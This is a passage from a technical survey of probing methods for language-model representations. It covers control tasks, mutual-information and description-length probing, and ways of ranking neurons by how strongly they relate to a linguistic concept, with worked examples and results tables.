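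Zhang and Bowman suspected that the untrained network's vectors still contained the neighbouring words, and that a probe with enough examples could memorise which combinations of words went with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to name a nearby word from a vector. The probes were more accurate on the untrained network's vectors than on those of any trained network. A network with random weights has learned nothing about language, but a probe can still recover much of the input from its vectors.

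*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures because it did not correct for the number of tests. In the paper, a simple probe on a randomly initialised BERT reached nontrivial accuracy at predicting whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. The paper proposes comparing every finding with the same analysis of a randomised network. For probing, this eliminated some false discoveries and made other effects much smaller. The paper calls the test a low bar because a result can pass it and still have several incompatible explanations.

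### Probing as a measurement of information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction that control tasks rest on. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, which is how much the representation $R$ reduces uncertainty about the tag $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

Here $H(T)$ is the average number of bits needed to specify a tag when nothing else is known, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the number still needed once the vector is known. The second quantity depends on the true probabilities $p$, which nobody has. A probe supplies approximate probabilities $q$, and its cross-entropy loss is too high by exactly the distance between the two, called the KL divergence:

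$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The divergence is never negative, so $H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$ is a lower bound on the mutual information. A better probe gives a tighter bound, regardless of its size. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend using the most accurate probe available. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, because people also have to memorise words to know a language.

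Their next step uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem by which processing data cannot add information about anything. Since BERT computes its vectors from the sentence $S$, they cannot contain more information about the tags than $S$ does. If no two sentences ever produce the same vectors, one can also recover the sentence from the vectors, at least in principle, so nothing is lost either:

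$$I(T;S) = I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)).$$

BERT's vectors then hold the same amount of information about parts of speech as the plain text. On this definition, a researcher would learn about the language from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT.

The equality requires every vector to be unique, which Pimentel and colleagues assumed because exact coincidences seemed extremely unlikely. Later work supports this assumption for GPT-type models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) acknowledges that single components of a transformer can map different vectors to the same output, but a model's inputs are sequences of tokens, not arbitrary vectors. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the hidden states for such inputs determine the text, under conditions that GPT-2 meets, although computing the text efficiently is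 hard.

Pimentel and colleagues also measured how much BERT's use of context adds. They replaced each BERT vector with a fastText vector, which is the same for a word in every sentence. They call such a replacement a control function, $c$, and define the gain as

$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)).$$

For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. BERT's vectors left 0.23 bits and fastText's left 0.39, so BERT's gain over fastText was 0.16 bits. The estimated gain was positive in five of the eleven languages tested. In Turkish it was −0.13 bits. The true gain cannot be negative, by the data-processing inequality, so the probe had learned less well from BERT's vectors with the data available. For dependency relations, the gain was positive in every language, but the largest, in English, was 12% of the initial uncertainty.

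### Ease of extraction and description length

The negative gains show the gap between the theorem and a real experiment, where data are limited and some representations are easier to learn from than others. Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT may make syntax easier to extract and urge researchers to define ease of extraction rigorously. Ease of extraction matters because any later layer or other system that uses the vectors also has limited capacity.

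Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, combine the two equations above into one:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

A low loss can come from an informative representation or from a probe that has learned the task well, a distinction Hewitt and Liang drew. Suppose that $H(T)$ is 3.61 bits. A representation with 3.4 bits of information and a divergence of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.31, and so does one with 3.5 bits and a divergence of 0.2. If every layer preserves the whole sentence, the information is the same at all layers, and any difference in loss comes from how well the probes learned the task.

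Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count the effort of learning as part of the result. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the tags, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both had the same trained probe, a tag to which it gave probability $p$ would take $-\log_2 p$ bits to send, so good predictions would make the message short. But Bob has no probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to provide him with one.

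The online code does this without sending any weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the probe's design, its random starting weights and its training procedure. They divide the $n$ words into blocks that end at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$. Alice sends the first block of tags without a model, which costs $\log_2 K$ bits per tag if there are $K$ possible tags. Both then train the same probe on this block, and Alice uses its probabilities to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the tags. If $q_j$ is the probability that the probe in use at word $j$ gives to the correct tag, the total is

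$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{j=t_1+1}^{n} \log_2 q_j.$$

Suppose there are four tags and 400 words, in blocks of 100, 100 and 200. The first block takes 200 bits to encode. If the probe then gives each correct tag a probability of 0.5, the second block takes 100 bits. If the retrained probe gives 0.9, the third takes about 30. The total is about 330 bits, compared with 800 without a probe. A probe that reached the same final accuracy more slowly would need more bits, because its early predictions would be worse.

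Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's task, using probes with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Code lengths are in thousands of bits, and layer 0 is the word vectors without context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

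At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones because a word's random tag never changes with context. The code for the random tags is still much longer, because the probe has to learn them word by word. Voita and Titov repeated the layer-0 comparison with ten probe designs. In eight of them, accuracy was no higher on the real tags than on the random ones, but the code for the real tags was shorter in all ten. The ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy also changed with the random seed, while their ranking by code length did not.

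A second method, the variational code, sends the probe's weights explicitly and uses fewer bits for those that need less precision. It gave similar results and also removed units the probe did not need. At layer 1, the probe's two hidden layers kept 55 and 35 units for real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for random tags.

Description length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. In another experiment, randomising ELMo's weights above the word vectors reduced accuracy on parts of speech only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but increased the online code from 192,000 to 294,000 bits.

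However, selectivity and description length rank ELMo's layers differently. The code for real tags is shorter at layer 1, but selectivity is higher at layer 2 because it subtracts the control. Random tags are harder to learn from layer 2, so the gap between the codes for random and real tags is also larger there, at 602,000 bits compared with 419,000 at layer 1. Parts of speech are easiest to learn from layer 1, but they are more distinct from word identity at layer 2. Like selectivity, code length depends on the experimenter's choice of probe design and dataset, as Belinkov notes.

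### What control tasks assume

Zhu and Rudzicz also showed that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent in theory. If researchers measure both with cross-entropy and the randomisation is perfect, the two methods' errors differ only by terms that do not depend on the representation.

Their experimental support for this is weaker than their conclusion. They ranked more than 10,000 probe configurations by selectivity and by gain, and the correlations between the two rankings were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would mean the same order. They call this high agreement because the correlations were no better when they measured a single criterion by accuracy and by cross-entropy. This suggests that the choice of measure matters about as much as the choice of control.

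The derivation also assumes that the random tags are independent of the representation. This is doubtful, because each random tag depends on the word, and the representation usually identifies the word. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, encountered this problem when they tried to probe without a separate classifier. They placed 200 trainable artificial tokens before the sentence so that GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, would produce the part-of-speech tag as its next token. They compared this method with two ordinary probes, one on the trained GPT-2 and one on a copy with random weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

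| Method | Trained, real tags | Trained, random tags | Untrained, real tags | Untrained, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Two-layer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

On the trained model, prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three, at 19.8 points, so it appears to learn the most by itself. On the untrained model it appears to learn the least, since always guessing the most frequent tag would give 12.6%. Li and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the control task. If random tags tested only the probe, accuracy on them would be the same for both models, but it was much lower on the untrained model for all three methods. A control task therefore measures the probe and the representation together.

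However, an untrained network may be an unfair test of prompting. Li and colleagues suggest that the artificial tokens work by steering the network's own processing, which random weights would disrupt. Prompting could therefore fail on an untrained network but still learn a good deal from its labels on a trained one.

### How many examples a comparison needs

Most probing studies compare two set-ups, such as two models or two layers, and a small dataset can hide a real difference. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, measured statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real difference. Researchers usually aim for at least 0.8. For each dataset size, Zhu and colleagues repeatedly sampled test sentences and checked how often the difference was significant. Their significance test considered only the sentences that one probe got right and the other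 got wrong.

The number of test sentences needed to detect a difference in accuracy varied greatly. On the task of detecting swapped words, 256 were enough to distinguish BERT from a copy damaged by brief training on scrambled text, whose accuracy differed by about 13 points. On telling past from present tense, BERT led GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors, by only about 3 points in the largest sample. Detecting that difference took more than 1,024 test sentences, and 4,096 were enough when combined with 16,384 for training. Even 16,384 test sentences did not distinguish a linear probe from a small nonlinear one on swapped words, perhaps because the two were equally accurate.

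Zhu and colleagues also offer a formula for estimating the required size from a pilot study, but it is not safe to use. It counts the possible linear probes as $2^{32} \times (D+1)$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions, but a probe with $D+1$ weights, each with $2^{32}$ possible values, has $(2^{32})^{D+1}$ possible settings. With the correct count, the recommendation for 768 dimensions would be more than 300 times larger, and the original recommendations were already far above the sizes that proved sufficient.

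### A control for chains of thought

Random tags for word types suit properties of words, but Belinkov found it less clear how to extend the idea to other properties. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adapted the idea to chains of thought, the reasoning steps a model writes before its answer. They copied each hidden state from such a chain into a second run, in which the same model had to answer the question immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it did not. They trained a linear probe to predict this label from the state alone and tested it on questions outside its training data. Over 25 reasoning tasks, the mean AUC was 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

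Mehrafarin and Konstas controlled for a state's position in a chain rather than for word identity. Early states recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by working out a state's position. The first control gives all states at the same position one random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognising positions. The second shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. This preserves each position's success rate, but the labels no longer show which questions' states recover the answer.

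For Llama, control probes reached a mean AUC of 0.62 with the first method and 0.55 with the second, for selectivities of 0.22 and 0.28. For Qwen, the selectivities were 0.20 and 0.26. Selectivity against the shuffled labels was positive for all 25 tasks in both models, though barely for Qwen on questions about causes, where the probe itself was close to chance at 0.52. Position therefore cannot account for most of the probes' success. The word at that point in the chain still might account for it, since neither control tests for that. For example, states may be more likely to recover the answer when the model has just written a number.

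## Ranking neurons by their link to a concept

A probe that passes these checks shows that a representation contains information about a property, but not which of its numbers carry that information. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, call the search for those numbers intrinsic probing. Ideally, a researcher would find the set $C$ of at most $k$ neurons that best predicts the property $z$ on held-out words:

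$$C^{\star} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{|C| \le k} \sum_{i} \log p_C\big(z^{(i)} \mid h_C^{(i)}\big),$$

where $h_C$ is the part of the vector that belongs to the neurons in $C$. Trying every set is out of the question, since a BERT layer with 768 dimensions has about $2 \times 10^{22}$ sets of ten. Adding the best neuron one at a time is cheaper, but with an ordinary probe it requires a new round of training for every candidate. Choosing 50 neurons this way takes on the order of 38,400 probes for a single property.

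Researchers therefore use shortcuts that rank all the neurons by how strongly they are tied to the concept. The first three methods below were developed for hidden-state dimensions, and the fourth for MLP activations.

### Weights of a linear probe

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, train one linear probe on the whole vector and derive the ranking from its weights $\theta$. They call this linguistic correlation analysis. Their loss adds two penalties to the usual cross-entropy, a combination known as the elastic net:

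$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(z_i \mid h_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2.$$

The L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights and pushes many weights to zero. The L2 penalty adds up their squares, which spreads the weight over neurons that vary together. Dalvi and colleagues wanted both because they expected to find some properties in single neurons and others in groups.

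One method ranks neurons by sorting them for each tag by absolute weight and taking neurons from the top until they account for a small percentage of the tag's total weight. It then raises the percentage step by step and adds the new neurons to the end of the list. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) noticed that every tag contributes equally to this list. If ten neurons matter for one tag and only two for another, the first ten places go to five neurons from each, so three unimportant neurons rank above five important ones. Antverg and Belinkov instead rank each neuron by its average absolute weight over all tags.

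The penalties also have to be set. Dalvi and colleagues chose $10^{-5}$ for both by hand. Durrani and colleagues automated the choice by maximising

$$S(\lambda_1, \lambda_2) = 0.5\,(A_t - A_b) - 0.5\,(A_z - A_l).$$

Here $A_t$ and $A_b$ are the probe's accuracies when given only the top or bottom 20% of neurons, $A_z$ is the accuracy of a probe without penalties, and $A_l$ is the accuracy with them. The first term rewards a wide accuracy gap between top and bottom neurons, so that gap is only weak evidence that the final ranking is right.

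### A greedy Gaussian probe

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suspected that weights are an unreliable guide because they depend on how strongly neurons correlate, how much each one varies and how the penalties are set. They preferred to choose neurons by how well they predict the property, which requires a probe that works on any subset without retraining. Their solution is to describe the vectors of each value $v$ of a property, such as past or present tense, by a multivariate Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_v$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_v$. Bayes' rule then turns these distributions into a classifier:

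$$p(v \mid h) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_v, \Sigma_v)\, p(v)}{\sum_{v'} \mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_{v'}, \Sigma_{v'})\, p(v')}.$$

Deleting some neurons' entries from $\mu_v$, and their rows and columns from $\Sigma_v$, gives the probe for the remaining neurons. The method starts with the neuron that gives held-out labels the highest likelihood, then repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves the likelihood alongside those already chosen.

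The method of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues is weakened by its assumption that activations follow a Gaussian distribution. Adding a neuron cannot lower the true mutual information, but their estimates fell after a certain number of neurons. They therefore report the best estimate for any subset of the neurons selected so far. Stanczak, Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, saw the same decline and attributed it to dimensions that the Gaussian describes badly. Their own probe, which shares one set of parameters across all subsets of neurons, generally did better than the linear probe.

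### Differences between averages

Antverg and Belinkov's method, Probeless, involves no training. It averages the representations of all words with label $z$ to get a vector $q(z)$, then adds up the absolute differences between the averages for each pair of labels:

$$r = \sum_{z, z'} \lvert q(z) - q(z') \rvert.$$

The result $r$ has one number per neuron, and the neuron with the largest number comes first. For a property with two labels, such as singular and plural, this ranks neurons by the distance between the two averages.

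### Sparse probing

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, limit how many neurons a linear probe may use. For a yes-or-no feature, such as whether a text is in French, they solve

$$\min_{w,\,b} \; \mathcal{L}(w, b) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert w \rVert_0 \le k,$$

where $\lVert w \rVert_0$ is the number of non-zero weights. With $k = 1$ the probe has to rely on a single neuron. For small $k$, Gurnee and colleagues use an optimisation algorithm that can prove that no other set of $k$ neurons gives a lower loss. For larger $k$ they train a probe, keep the neurons with the largest weights, retrain on those and repeat until $k$ are left.

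To save computation, both procedures first discard all but the neurons with the largest differences between class averages, the same measure Probeless uses. The proof of optimality therefore covers only the remaining neurons.

### Three neurons, ranked four ways

An invented example shows how much the methods can disagree. Suppose three neurons respond to whether a noun is plural, and half the nouns are plural. Neuron 1's average activation is 1 higher for plural nouns than for singular ones, and neuron 2 is an exact copy of neuron 1. For neuron 3 the difference is 10, but its noise is also ten times as large. The noise is Gaussian, and neuron 3's noise is independent of the other two neurons' noise.

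| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 (copy) | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the averages | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Gap divided by noise | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Probeless score | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Probe weight, weak L1 penalty | 4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Probe weight, weak L2 penalty | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |

Each neuron alone would classify 84% of nouns correctly. Probeless still scores neuron 3 far higher than the others, only because its activations are on a larger scale. Dividing each neuron's score by the standard deviation of its activations would produce a three-way tie. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) proposes a variant called MeanSelect, which makes a similar correction by dividing the difference between averages by the range of the neuron's activations.

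A linear probe instead gives more weight to the copies. The best probe gives neuron 3 a weight of $10/5^2 = 0.4$ and the two copies a combined weight of $1/0.5^2 = 4$. Since the copies always have the same activation, only the sum of their weights affects the predictions. The L1 penalty on the two is 4 however the weight is divided, so one copy can end up at the top of the ranking and the other at the bottom. The L2 penalty is $4^2 + 0^2 = 16$ if one copy has all the weight but $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$ if the weight is split equally, so an L2 penalty leads to an equal split. An elastic net does too, because its L1 part is the same for every split and its L2 part is smallest for an equal one. But splitting the weight equally among many copies can push them down the ranking. With 20 copies, each would get a weight of 0.2 and rank below neuron 3.

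A strong L1 penalty would reverse the order. Neuron 3 needs only a tenth of the weight to move the score by the same amount, so keeping it adds the least to the penalty, and the copies' weights drop to zero first. The example supports all three of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' suspicions about weights.

Scale does not affect their own method. It can pick any of the three neurons first, but its first two picks are always neuron 3 and one of the copies, which together classify 92% of nouns correctly. The other copy comes last because it adds nothing. A sparse probe with $k = 2$ would choose the same pair unless the initial filter had removed the copies. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss important neurons that duplicate others.

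The best ranking depends on its purpose. If two neurons carry the same information about plurals, someone who wants the smallest set that predicts plurals should include only one of them, but someone who wants to remove the information from the model has to find both.

### Localised and distributed properties

Researchers have used these rankings to find out whether a property is concentrated in a few neurons or spread over many. Dalvi and colleagues studied recurrent networks trained to translate or to predict the next word. For each tag in the translation models, they counted the neurons that together held 25% of the probe's weight. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took several dozen neurons each. Question adverbs such as "where" and the mark at the end of a sentence took fewer than ten, and the names of months only a couple. Nine of the ten words that most activated one neuron in an English-to-French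 model were months, and the other was "presidential". Another neuron responded to words like "no", "nothing" and "neither". The activation of a third varied with position, going from strongly negative at the start of a sentence to strongly positive at the end.

One way to test a neuron ranking is to hide most of the neurons from the trained probe. In a translation model, a probe for English parts of speech was 93.5% accurate with all neurons, 69.8% with only the top-ranked tenth and 15.8% with only the bottom tenth. Retraining the probe on each tenth raised accuracy to 89.1% for the top and 80.6% for the bottom, so even the lowest-ranked neurons contained a good deal of information. But giving each word its most frequent tag was right 91.6% of the time. The full vector improved on this by less than two points, so many highly ranked neurons may mainly help to identify the word.

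Durrani and colleagues asked how many neurons a probe needs to come within about half a point of the accuracy it reaches with all neurons. They pooled the neurons from every layer of four models: BERT, ELMo, a transformer version of ELMo, and XLNet, a transformer of BERT's size trained to predict words in varying orders. One of their tasks was chunking, which means dividing a sentence into short phrases.

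| Task | BERT | XLNet | Transformer ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 9,984 | 9,984 | 7,168 | 3,072 |
| Parts of speech | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 430 (6%) | 368 (12%) |
| Semantic tags | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 716 (10%) | 307 (10%) |
| Chunking | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) | 860 (12%) | 983 (32%) |
| CCG supertags | 1,500 (15%) | 1,500 (15%) | 2,365 (33%) | 1,014 (33%) |

Tasks that depend on sentence structure took more neurons than those that depend mostly on the word. The exact numbers depend on the chosen tolerance. With a looser threshold of two points, 250 neurons were enough for parts of speech in BERT. The choice of neurons also mattered less for CCG supertags than for parts of speech. With 80% of BERT's neurons hidden, supertag accuracy was 75.1% when the top-ranked neurons were kept and 71.1% when a random set was kept. For parts of speech, the accuracies were 90.2%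 and 28.5%.

Selectivity for parts of speech in BERT rose from 14.5 to 31.7 points when the probe used only the 400 selected neurons. Durrani and colleagues take this as a sign that their selection works. Some of the rise would probably occur with any 400 neurons, because a probe for 45 tags then has 18,000 weights instead of about 450,000 and can memorise less.

In most of the models, the selected neurons for parts of speech and semantic tags were mainly in the lower layers, and those for CCG supertags were mainly in the final layers. BERT was the exception, with selected neurons for every task spread across all its layers. XLNet used about as many neurons as BERT in total but far fewer for each tag. Its neurons were more often tied to a single tag than BERT's, which tended to serve several.

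Torroba Hennigen and colleagues examined single grammatical attributes, such as tense or case, in 36 languages. They compared the final layer of multilingual BERT with fastText's context-free vectors. On average, about 35 of BERT's 768 dimensions captured most of the information that could be extracted about an attribute, compared with about 10 in fastText. Two fastText dimensions removed 31% of the uncertainty about an attribute, roughly twice as much as two BERT dimensions. With 50 dimensions, the difference was 5 percentage points.

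They measured information because accuracy had proved misleading. For Latin, their probe was right slightly more than 65% of the time, but always guessing the most common value did equally well, and the estimated information was close to zero.

### Single neurons in larger models

Gurnee and colleagues applied sparse probing to more than 100 features in seven models from Pythia, a family of GPT-type models. The models ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some features of a whole text seemed to have a dedicated neuron. One neuron was active almost only in French text. Another, in the model with about a billion parameters, responded to the word "return" in Go code but not in code written in other programming languages, many of which also use this keyword.

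Setting such a neuron to zero worsened predictions mainly on the kind of text it responds to. Removing one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 MLP neurons, and by 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000. Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons are specific to one concept but stress that this is hard to prove, since a neuron might also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample.

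Compound words gave the opposite result. For each of 21 phrases such as "social security", Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that responded to the phrase but not to either word in other combinations. Many neurons seemed to do this almost perfectly, but on a broader range of text they also responded to a wide variety of unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the data, because the phrase activated all three while each responded to a different assortment of other phrases. Superposition predicts this pattern. Individual neurons also detected the compound words better than random directions in the same space did, which supports treating MLP neurons as meaningful units.

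Larger models represented features with fewer neurons on average, but the trend varied by feature. Programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated with size, while parts of speech and compound words changed little. Some features may even spread across more neurons. For instance, a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

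The choice of examples strongly affects what a sparse probe appears to find. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were section headings. The headings hardly affected the score because the probing dataset had so many other non-title words. Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that picked out athletes in particular sports. When they averaged the activations for every token in the vocabulary, most of these neurons responded to the sport in general, and the "hockey player" neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

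### When a reversed ranking wins

Researchers usually evaluate a ranking by training a probe on the top $k$ neurons and measuring its accuracy, often with the same kind of probe that produced the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov call this the first of two pitfalls, because a high score can come from a good ranking or a good probe. To separate the two, they paired the linear and Gaussian probes with the same seven rankings: the linear, Gaussian and Probeless rankings, the reverse of each, and a random order. They tested all 14 combinations with up to 150 neurons in 156 configurations, each consisting of a language, a grammatical attribute and one of three layers of multilingual BERT. They used nine languages and 13 attributes, though not every language has every attribute.

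In nearly half of the configurations, every ranking did better than the random order, and the random order did better than every reversed ranking. The rest followed two stranger patterns. In one, given enough neurons, the Gaussian probe with a random or even a reversed ranking was more accurate than the linear probe with its own best neurons. In the other, the linear probe with a random or reversed ranking was more accurate than the Gaussian probe with its own best neurons. Someone who compared the probes only with their own rankings would have attributed the better probe's advantage to its ranking.

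The probes caused both patterns. Beyond a certain number of neurons, the Gaussian probe was less selective than the linear one in every configuration, meaning that it memorised more. Memorising helps most with parts of speech, because many of the words are determiners, pronouns and other function words with a fixed tag. Most part-of-speech configurations followed the first pattern. In the second pattern, the activations did not fit a Gaussian distribution, and the Gaussian probe was sometimes less accurate than always guessing the most common label.

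A fairer comparison keeps the probe fixed and changes only the ranking. The linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own for small sets of neurons, but it did better with its own for larger sets. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that the Gaussian ranking falls behind because its greedy search considers a shrinking share of the possible sets as it goes on and passes over informative neurons whose activations aren't Gaussian. Probeless usually did worse than both, but it did best when they changed the neurons and measured the effect on the model's output. All three rankings were informative, since both probes were significantly more accurate with any of them than with a random order.

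Gurnee and colleagues present their provably optimal search as an answer to this pitfall. With this search, a low score can no longer be due to a poor choice among the neurons considered. However, the set it finds is optimal only for a linear probe on one labelled dataset, and only among neurons that pass a filter that depends on the scale of the activations.

### Agreement between rankings

Researchers can also compare rankings directly, without a probe. Antverg and Belinkov found that the top 100 Probeless neurons for grammatical number in Spanish and in French had 70 in common at layer 7 of multilingual BERT. Two random selections of 100 neurons out of 768 would have $100 \times 100 / 768 \approx 13$ in common on average. The natural explanation is that the model represents singular and plural in much the same way in both languages. Stanczak and colleagues also conclude that the grammatical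 representations of pre-trained models are entangled across languages.

However, Probeless itself may contribute to the overlap. Linear rankings agreed less across languages, and Gaussian rankings hardly agreed at all. If a few neurons have unusually large activations, Probeless tends to rank them highly for every property, as it did with neuron 3. This tendency can't fully explain the results in multilingual BERT, where some pairs of rankings overlapped less than chance would predict. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, no pair overlapped less than chance would predict, even when the two attributes were different. Antverg and Belinkov infer that some of XLM-R's neurons encode several attributes, but large differences in the scale of neurons' activations could produce the same result.

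Fan and colleagues turned agreement into a method of evaluation. Nobody has a list of the correct neurons for a concept, and several different sets may be equally good. Accuracy is not much help either: in BERT, a linear probe on 100 random neurons averaged 92% on parts of speech, compared with 95% to 98% on the top 100 from four ranking methods. Fan and colleagues therefore treated each method as a voter, on the assumption that neurons chosen by many methods are more likely to be informative. If $S_m$ is the set of top neurons from method $m$, and there are $M$ methods, then

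$$\mathrm{AvgOverlap}(m) = \frac{1}{M-1} \sum_{m' \neq m} \frac{\lvert S_m \cap S_{m'} \rvert}{\lvert S_m \cup S_{m'} \rvert}.$$

For example, two lists of ten neurons that have five in common have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33. A second measure, NeuronVote, takes order into account. Neurons get more points the nearer they are to the top of each list, and their total points determine a consensus list. A method's score is its list's overlap with the consensus list.

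The comparison covers six methods. Three are linear probes that differ only in their penalty (L1, L2 or elastic net), and the others are the Gaussian probe, Probeless and IoU. IoU sets an activation threshold for each neuron, then divides the number of words that have the concept and activate the neuron above the threshold by the number that meet at least one of those two conditions. The scores below are averages for part-of-speech concepts in three layers of BERT, using the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons.

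| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic net | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| L1 | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| L2 | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random order | 0.021 | 0.021 |

The highest agreement between any two methods was 66% of their top neurons, for Probeless and the elastic net in one comparison. The elastic net scored a little higher than Probeless in BERT's first layer for parts of speech, and in its first and sixth layers for semantic tags, so Fan and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they call Probeless the most consistent method across all layers and models. Probeless held up better in the last layer, where the scores of the L1 and elastic-net probes dropped sharply. Fan and colleagues attribute the drop to stronger correlations between neurons there.

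Fan and colleagues acknowledge that when rankings are scored by voting, similar methods can outvote a better one. Half of the methods compared here are versions of the same linear probe. The Gaussian ranking's low score is also hard to interpret, since Antverg and Belinkov found it the best of their three for small sets of neurons. The Gaussian method's greedy search skips a neuron that duplicates one already chosen, such as the second copy in the example, while Probeless gives both copies the same score. A ranking that avoids duplicates will disagree with rankings that include them, even if every neuron it selects is informative.

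## Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

One line of algebra shows how a probe can be accurate even though the model does not use the information it finds. Suppose a model computes the score of a possible next word as $u \cdot h$, and a probe detects plural nouns from $w \cdot h$. Moving the representation by an amount $a$ along the probe's direction changes the word's score to

$$u \cdot (h + a w) = u \cdot h + a\,(u \cdot w).$$

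If $u$ and $w$ are at right angles, $u \cdot w$ is zero and the score stays the same, however accurate the probe. Researchers can't infer $u$ from the probe's accuracy. In practice, though, how easily a property can be extracted is often related to whether the model uses it. Belinkov cites Lovering and colleagues (2021), who found that models tended to make predictions consistent with a property when it was easy to extract, as measured by description length. But to determine whether a model uses a particular property, researchers have to change either the model's training data or its activations.

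### Properties that could not help with the task

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to turn sentences into vectors for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some of the networks on control datasets, in which a chosen property has the same value in every sentence. In one, all the main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose between the three answers. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples in which tense varied.

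They then probed all the networks on separate sentences in both tenses, and did the same for singular and plural subjects and objects. The table gives the probe's accuracy, in per cent, for a network that averages the states of a bidirectional LSTM. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
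| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The probe did almost equally well whether or not the property could have been useful to the model. The relevant words in the probe's test sentences did not occur in its training sentences, so it could not have memorised them.

Much of the information came from the pretrained GloVe word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors and trained on the full data, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even with random starting vectors, accuracy was about the same whether tense was constant (63.1%) or varied (63.8%). Training apparently does little to remove information that does no harm, and Zhang and Bowman had found that even an untrained LSTM preserves much of its input.

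Ravichander and colleagues found the same result in an artificial task that involved no grammar. They trained networks to judge whether two strings of the letters "a" and "b" began with the same letter, and inserted a "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. The "c" had no bearing on the answer, yet a probe could detect its presence from the trained network's vectors well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this information.

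The control datasets were not perfectly constant. The rules that selected past-tense sentences agreed with the original probing benchmark's labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained. Control datasets are also hard to build for language models, because almost any grammatical property helps to predict some word, so researchers usually edit the activations instead.

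### Amnesic probing

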